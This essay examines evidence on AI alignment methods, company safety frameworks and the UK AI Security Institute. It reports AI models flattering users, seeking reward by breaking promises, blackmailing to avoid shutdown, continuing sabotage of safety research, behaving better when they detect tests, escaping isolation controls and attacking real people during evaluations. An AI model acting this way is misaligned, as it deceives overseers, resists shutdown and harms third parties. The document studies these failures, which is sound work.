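They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of test results that varies most between models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation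 would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, judged by a model chosen to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
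| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A developer could therefore improve its results on the tests of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, by training a larger model, and then report progress on alignment. Scores on most of the bias tests were harder to raise this way. One exception was a version of BBQ with a 76.8% correlation. Google DeepMind and other developers reported results on it as safety results, although its creators had included it only as a comparison.

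Correlations between models cannot show whether RLHF works, however. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 model of the same size and original training, so greater scale cannot explain the 85% preference for InstructGPT. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction about a popular measure of calibration, a model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right. The measure is useful for comparing techniques on a single model, but across different models it mostly tracks accuracy. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a property is irrelevant to safety. More capable models may understand people's wishes better, though that improvement would then have come without any alignment research.

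The obvious remedy is to improve safety while holding general ability roughly constant. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to develop training methods that would do this for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

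These test results are better evidence for a claim about a method than chatbot sales are, because the tests could have exposed a fix that worked only on its own benchmark. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with harder problems, such as scalable oversight, for which nobody has an objective test of success.

### Training a model to please its judge

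Sycophancy, which had a negative correlation in the *Safetywashing* results, became a problem in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the new version.

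In a narrow sense, the method had worked, because users reward flattery and the training gave them more of it. Users' complaints also led OpenAI to correct the mistake quickly, which supports commercial testing. But users complained only because they recognised the flattery. If the model's errors had been too subtle to notice, users would have given it a thumbs-up and OpenAI would have had no complaints to act on.

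A model might also learn to pursue high scores for their own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency. A *reward-seeking* model does whatever it believes its grader will reward. The grader is whatever scores the model's output. Such a model is normally indistinguishable from one that shares its developer's aims, because the grader rewards what the developer wants and both models behave the same way.

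To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies were then given the same coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

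The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training for general capability, before any safety training. Earlier in training, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

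The gap is more reliable than the individual rates, because merely reading about honesty seems to have made the earlier version more honest, whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader. The same trend appeared across 14 coding tests where the disagreement was over trivial matters of style, though its strength varied. In a check of the method, a different model that the safety non-profit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar result from a second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports.

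None of this shows that the o3 sold to customers behaved the same way, since OpenAI gives its products safety training. The training described here was also capability training rather than the preference training that makes a chatbot. But RLHF also relies on a grader that stands in for what people want. Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training might teach a reward-seeking model only which behaviour earns approval in which setting. The model would then do well on alignment tests but could still behave differently when it detected no signs of grading.

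Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments. More varied training tasks may not remove it, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that shares its developer's aims.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic ran into a small version of the sufficiency problem when its models began to act on their own. In 2025, it found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in Claude 4, Anthropic's leading models at the time, and concluded that nothing in the training had encouraged blackmail. Nearly all of the alignment training was ordinary chat-based RLHF,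 which had been enough for a chatbot but did not cover a model that uses tools and makes decisions.

The researchers generated about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptation in dilemmas similar to those in the test. Training on these examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote them so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They also tried a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit.

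The researchers also trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, by now a much longer description of how Anthropic wants the model to behave. This cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the training material looked nothing like the test.

Training on test-like dilemmas, by contrast, did not improve results on separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such data, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A customer or regulator who relied on the test would have thought Sonnet 4.5 safer than it was. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, which is a reason for caution, but it published a result that reflects badly on a product it had sold.

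A related experiment helps to explain why examples of good behaviour alone may not be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same examples can fit more than one set of values, so a developer who looks only at the examples cannot tell which values a model has learned.

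The most recent assessment from inside a major adopter is discouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned to more immediate safety problems. He writes that safety staff increasingly need this research to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

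People who work with these techniques can accept the method claim and still doubt the sufficiency claim. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) also noted that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Doubts from an adopter's own staff deserve more weight than praise would, as with drug companies' studies of their own drugs. However, a safety researcher has more to gain from saying that the problem remains unsolved than a drug company has from reporting that its drug falls short.

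## Capability tests and company safety frameworks: from a non-profit's proposal to law

A developer that can't be sure its training has made a model safe can still test what the model is able to do, and hold it back until suitable protections are in place. Companies set out their rules for doing this in *safety frameworks*. By early 2026 twelve companies had one, and the European Union, California and New York had put some version of the idea into law or official guidance.

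### How a framework works

The company first names a dangerous ability and sets a *capability threshold*, the point at which a model would have too much of that ability. It then decides which safeguards a model over the threshold must have, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready. With these decisions made, it tests each new model for the ability.

A model crosses the first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic promises to protect any such model with classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), to vet users who want exemptions, to keep paying people to look for ways around the safeguards,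 and to guard the model against theft. A model crosses the second, higher threshold if it could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and judged the model to be over the first and short of the second, "with some uncertainty" (*System Card*, 2026). The company released a version called Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, and let only vetted customers use the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

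Anthropic's policy no longer requires the company to stop if its protections prove too weak. The company expects to keep risks low but does not guarantee it. The wording was much firmer in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### Who wrote the rules

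The idea came from METR, then still called ARC Evals and part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called for developers to pause if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded what their protections could handle. A developer could carry on without pausing if its rivals were racing ahead and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, but it had to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. METR presented this as a first step and expected voluntary promises to be insufficient.

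METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and still worked there. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks and pitch it.

Anthropic published the first such framework on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's own article, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Jaan Tallinn, another of the original donors, had led Anthropic's first big investment round. This adoption adds very little independent evidence, since the adopter, the proposer and the donors were in close contact.

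A California state senator and Britain's technology secretary had already discussed responsible scaling publicly by the time METR's article came out. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. The announcement named sixteen companies as signatories but didn't identify who drafted the commitments. The companies agreed to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Samsung, IBM and the Chinese developer Zhipu, none of which had any obligation to the original patrons. But they signed at an intergovernmental summit, where refusing would have been awkward and signing required no immediate action.

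The European Commission had thirteen independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they finished in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on risk, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a policy research centre, was vice-chair of another. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI and some of Bengio's research, although Bengio was famous long before that. The code allows a developer to go ahead with a model only if the developer judges the risks acceptable, using criteria it writes itself. Meta refused to sign the code, although it had published its own safety framework.

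In California, state senator Scott Wiener first proposed SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict and drew on their report. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

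New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Karnofsky agrees that much of the most promising regulation amounts to requiring companies to have such a framework. But he doesn't think lawmakers have come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. In his experience, they find it much easier to require what companies already do.

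Politicians had far weaker ties to the patrons than Anthropic did, and they could say no, as Newsom's veto shows, so their approval ought to count for more. But they mostly approved the part that burdened companies least. A legislature might well pass a disclosure law whether the tests behind the disclosures were good or bad, so the law is only weak evidence that the tests are good.

### Was the science ready?

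In 2023, METR called the science of testing for catastrophic risks "very new" and warned that researchers might be unable to build tests that detect danger early without constant false alarms.

The first serious use of a threshold showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Over nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky. A model may know a great deal of biology without being able to guide a novice through the practical work. The frameworks assumed that a company would know when its model had crossed a threshold, but Karnofsky now describes a potentially vast "grey zone" between being unable to show that a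 model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous.

The grey zone also undermines METR's exception for companies whose rivals won't stop. The exception relied on a company announcing an immediate danger and governments taking notice. If a company could say only that it was no longer sure its AI was safe, the announcement might achieve nothing or seem like a false alarm.

Vague evidence also leaves room for motivated judgment. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the old policy would then have required it to pause or slow down. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic's judgments were unreasonable, but he was in charge of much of this work, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

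Some thresholds have been hard even to define. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research was once the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By July 2026, one of its main criteria was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, that plausibly owed a lot to automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, so models improve by a factor of 9. At double the rate, a year would bring two such improvements, or a factor of 81. Testing a single model cannot measure this, so the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, and then judge how much of the difference AI caused.

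Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by then, five of them in 2026. In the latest, it admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a "strong argument" that the model is safe, and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. In October 2026, three years after METR's proposal, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still gathering good practice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observed that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. AISI hoped that its work with companies could later inform formal standards, though laws had already been passed.

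### Models that recognise tests

A test of ability can mislead if the model deliberately does badly, as can a test of behaviour if the model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call the second problem *evaluation awareness*, and it matters more as companies move from testing what a model can do to testing what it is inclined to do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model always passes a behavioural test and a dangerous one passes only when it detects that it is being tested. If the dangerous model detects 20% of tests, a pass should raise an observer's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 83%. If it detects 90%, a pass should raise that confidence only to 53%.

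AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. Considering this possibility does not necessarily change a model's behavior.

Anthropic's own audit addresses behaviour more directly. Its investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. They found both in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic didn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, an omission cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

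*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line, which told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added line, so some of the improvement may be real. But a company that ran only the labelled version of the test would have underestimated the new model's cheating rate on the unlabelled version by a factor of about five.

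Anthropic and AISI, which have examined these models most closely, disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect when someone is evaluating them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, through invalid reasoning, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Although good behaviour from a model that suspects a test should not count as important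 evidence, the researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think that nothing was at stake.

### When the promises became expensive

Companies had begun to loosen their promises before any of them had to keep a demanding one. Anthropic's first policy let it relax its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar right to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports.

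In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned its most demanding security standard, protection against theft by hostile states, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and increase transparency. Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, led the rewrite. He argues that no plausible effort could have met the old security standard in time without stopping or drastically slowing development, and that stopping while others continued would have let less careful rivals take the lead.

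Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular *risk reports*, which cover some unreleased models as well as public ones. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but came round to it, since they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. This counts in the new policy's favour, because Anthropic would have had more reason to avoid such unwelcome conclusions under the old one.

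OpenAI was the company that did pause. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI recounts the incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Under its new procedures, an automated monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must halt the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

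OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its current controls.

Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't expect any leading company to pause for a significant time on its own because of a safety framework. Two weeks may not count as a significant time, and accidents seem to have contributed more to the pauses than test scores did. OpenAI also had its reputation to repair. Even so, when a company gives up training time and a good deal of computing power after examining its own models, that supports the problem claim more strongly than a signature in Seoul does. Neither pause shows that the tests in OpenAI's framework work well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that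 OpenAI was rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

The thresholds did have some effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for the company. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards as a result of the classification.

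OpenAI also wants to borrow the *safety case* from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

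By December, OpenAI was proposing shared thresholds for the whole industry, so that a careful company wouldn't fall behind by waiting. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company left open both the exact threshold and how a model would pass. In the same week, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

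### The case for writing rules early

Supporters of early rules can accept nearly all of these criticisms. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as a safeguard, and that the safeguard would halve the chance of it. Then the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. No existing test could distinguish a risk of 1 in 5,000 from a risk of zero, but a government wouldn't need to wait for one that could.

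METR added an argument for people who thought the danger was exaggerated. If thresholds depend on test results, developers can continue as long as the tests find no dangerous capabilities. Companies would also get practice at running tests and fixing safeguards, and regulators could later build on their experience. OpenAI makes a similar case for agreeing on basic safeguards now and strengthening them as everyone learns more.

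Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks are the best example of a safety framework working. Karnofsky believes that the company would never have made its models so resistant to biological and chemical misuse without something like its policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He isn't sure that it was worth all the effort. The policy worked less well for security, where he worries that a focus on preventing model theft drew attention away from duller, more general improvements.

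The calculation also changes when a safeguard is burdensome or could backfire. If a careful company's pause lets a careless one take the lead, the pause might increase the risk, so a false alarm is serious. Early rules are easiest to defend when they impose little burden and are easy to revise, like a duty to publish a framework. A legislator who thinks today's tests are poor can still vote for such a duty, and may even hope that publication will improve them. Publication at least gives critics material to examine, as when cheema read Anthropic's report on its own model and complained about the missing effects of evaluation awareness.

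## The UK AI Security Institute and its alignment fund

Under a safety framework, a company's own employees test the models it wants to sell. In 2023 the British government set up its own laboratory, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests models from rival companies, employs alignment researchers and funds alignment research by others. If government adoption can provide independent evidence about the field, AISI is a good place to look for it.

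### A laboratory inside a ministry

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began as the taskforce that Britain announced in April 2023, and became an institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who have priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its funding looks secure for a while. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for AISI in 2025. That money is part of a £2 billion AI budget, which Highways Magazine says covers the four financial years from 2026-27, so AISI's share is about £60 million a year.

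By the spring of 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on the companies' goodwill. The companies also benefit, since AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. A developer might well accept this free help regardless of its view of alignment research.

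Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several of them, including the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Sharing the software saves a lot of duplicated work, but a fault in it could mislead every country that uses it.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech.

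Ministers told Parliament that the institute's name suited what the team had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. But the institute's stated goal in 2023 was broader. It aimed to "explore all the risks", including social ones, according to eWeek. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the press that the government seemed to be pivoting from safety to national security, UKAuthority reports.

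Kyle's examples were all of people misusing AI, whereas alignment researchers worry about AI that misbehaves without anyone asking it to. AISI still launched its alignment fund five months later. A government that had taken up alignment because it was fashionable could have dropped it instead, and hardly anyone outside the field would have noticed. The Labour ministers in charge had inherited the institute from a Conservative government, so the work continued through a change of government as well as the removal of "safety" from the institute's name.

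The government still listens to AISI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a committee of MPs part of a letter in which AISI's directors described companies using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The same day, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His support adds little to the letter as evidence about the danger, because he was passing on AISI's assessment rather than checking it.

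### Where its leaders came from

Some of AISI's leaders came from well outside the field. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor, and Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The technical leaders had closer ties to the field. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist until he left in 2026, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind and helped develop RLHF and debate. Chris Summerfield, the research director, came from the University of Oxford. Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board.

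These people are hard to sort into companies, universities and patron-funded groups. Open Philanthropy has funded both OpenAI and some of Bengio's research, so people who work at a company or university are not necessarily independent of the original patrons. Irving had said publicly that alignment matters long before he joined the government, and his appointment is not further evidence that it does.

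The ministers and Treasury officials who approved the budget had no such history, and they had plenty of other things to spend £240 million on. Their decision is therefore stronger evidence that the danger is worth investigating. But they presumably had to rely on people like Irving to judge whether the research was any good.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The alignment fund, called the Alignment Project, has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million. According to OpenAI, grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million and may come with computing power and expert advice. Besides machine learning, the fund covers complexity theory (the study of how hard a problem is for any computer), economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

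The UK AI Security Institute names sixteen backers, itself included. They differ a good deal in how close they are to the field:

| Connection to the field | Backers |
|---|---|
| Set up to work on or invest in AI safety | The British, Canadian and Australian safety institutes; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund |
| AI developers and cloud providers | OpenAI; Anthropic; Microsoft; Amazon Web Services |
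| General funders of science and technology | UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR); Schmidt Sciences; Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Venture capital | Sympatico Ventures |

Neither Coefficient Giving nor Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund appears on the list, which supports the view that the field has found new money. Most of the general science funders, which would otherwise be the best outside evidence, have ties to governments or AI companies. UK Research and Innovation and ARIA spend the same government's money as AISI, Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's contribution, and CIFAR runs research for the Canadian safety institute. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is perhaps the clearest case of a large funder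 whose absence would not have raised questions.

OpenAI's $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, makes up roughly a fifth of the fund. This is awkward because AISI also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI says its money pays for more of the projects AISI had already vetted and doesn't influence the selection. The sum is small enough that OpenAI could have given it for goodwill alone.

OpenAI's stated reasons for the grant are more informative than the amount. It wants independent teams to work on ideas unlike its own, because "today's dominant methods" may not scale as it expects. A company that was sure of its methods would have less reason to fund alternatives. The grant therefore supports the problem claim and, if anything, counts slightly against the sufficiency claim.

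### Specialists from other fields

Four of the fund's seven expert advisers have ties to AI safety or to AI companies. Buck Shlegeris runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, and Bengio also advises AISI itself. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

The other three, who hold university posts in neighbouring subjects, are the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the Boston University computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, and Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neuroscience at New York University. People with their training would probably notice faults that a machine-learning researcher would miss. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise the fund for seeking provable guarantees, meaning methods with a mathematical argument for their safety that other mathematicians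 could check. Mattar argues that research on human intelligence can help guide the development of aligned AI.

None of the advisers says that existing methods work. Kolter, despite his closer ties, writes that researchers still have a great deal to do just to make the field's goals concrete. The advisers' support is decent evidence that serious people from other disciplines think the problem deserves attention, but it doesn't show how mature the research is.

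The grants could produce better evidence than the endorsements have. If a cryptographer with no earlier stake in the field spends two years trying to break a proposed proof about debate, other people will learn something about the research that they couldn't learn from a list of backers, whether the proof fails or survives. An economist's decision to accept £500,000 to work on alignment is weaker evidence, because it mostly shows that the economist wanted the funding.

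### Why the alignment leads left

In June 2026, less than a year after the fund opened, three of the people behind it, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, left AISI to found Resolution, at first called Sequent, with four researchers from Timaeus. One of the four, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured university post to work on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Timaeus uses to study how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

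The founders' announcement includes the heading "Alignment is not on track", but below it they say only that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time for superintelligence, which they think could arrive within a few years. They are blunter about the companies, where they believe most safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. A developer that relies only on experiments may find a technique that works but not learn when it will fail.

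Resolution wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. One would be a proof that a training scheme such as debate leads to an acceptably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough data and training time. Researchers have such proofs for some simple learning systems but not for neural networks, and the founders don't expect to produce one for neural networks either. They hope to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions. They admit that all of their bets could fail. They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles.

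They criticise the companies, not the government they were leaving, but a ministry would have struggled to match the funding that followed. According to Resolution, Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant consists of $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the guaranteed part alone is worth about £81 million, three times the size of the Alignment Project and more than AISI's annual budget. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, although the founders intend to look for others.

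Supporters of the network account can point to Irving's career. He worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy funded, and then at DeepMind before joining the government and helping to build its alignment programme. He left for an organisation that the same donor now funds alone. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. That is fast for such a sum, and suggests that the donor relied heavily on what it already knew about the people involved.

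Irving had been chief scientist of the institute, which tests unreleased models from competing companies, and he left doubting that the companies' methods would be enough. He was also raising money, which gave him a reason to stress how much remained to be done. Even allowing for that, his departure is hard to read as a sign that he thought the field was mature.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI had been testing models for misalignment for some time before Irving left. In one set of tests, researchers placed Claude models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research to see whether they would continue. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never.

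UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

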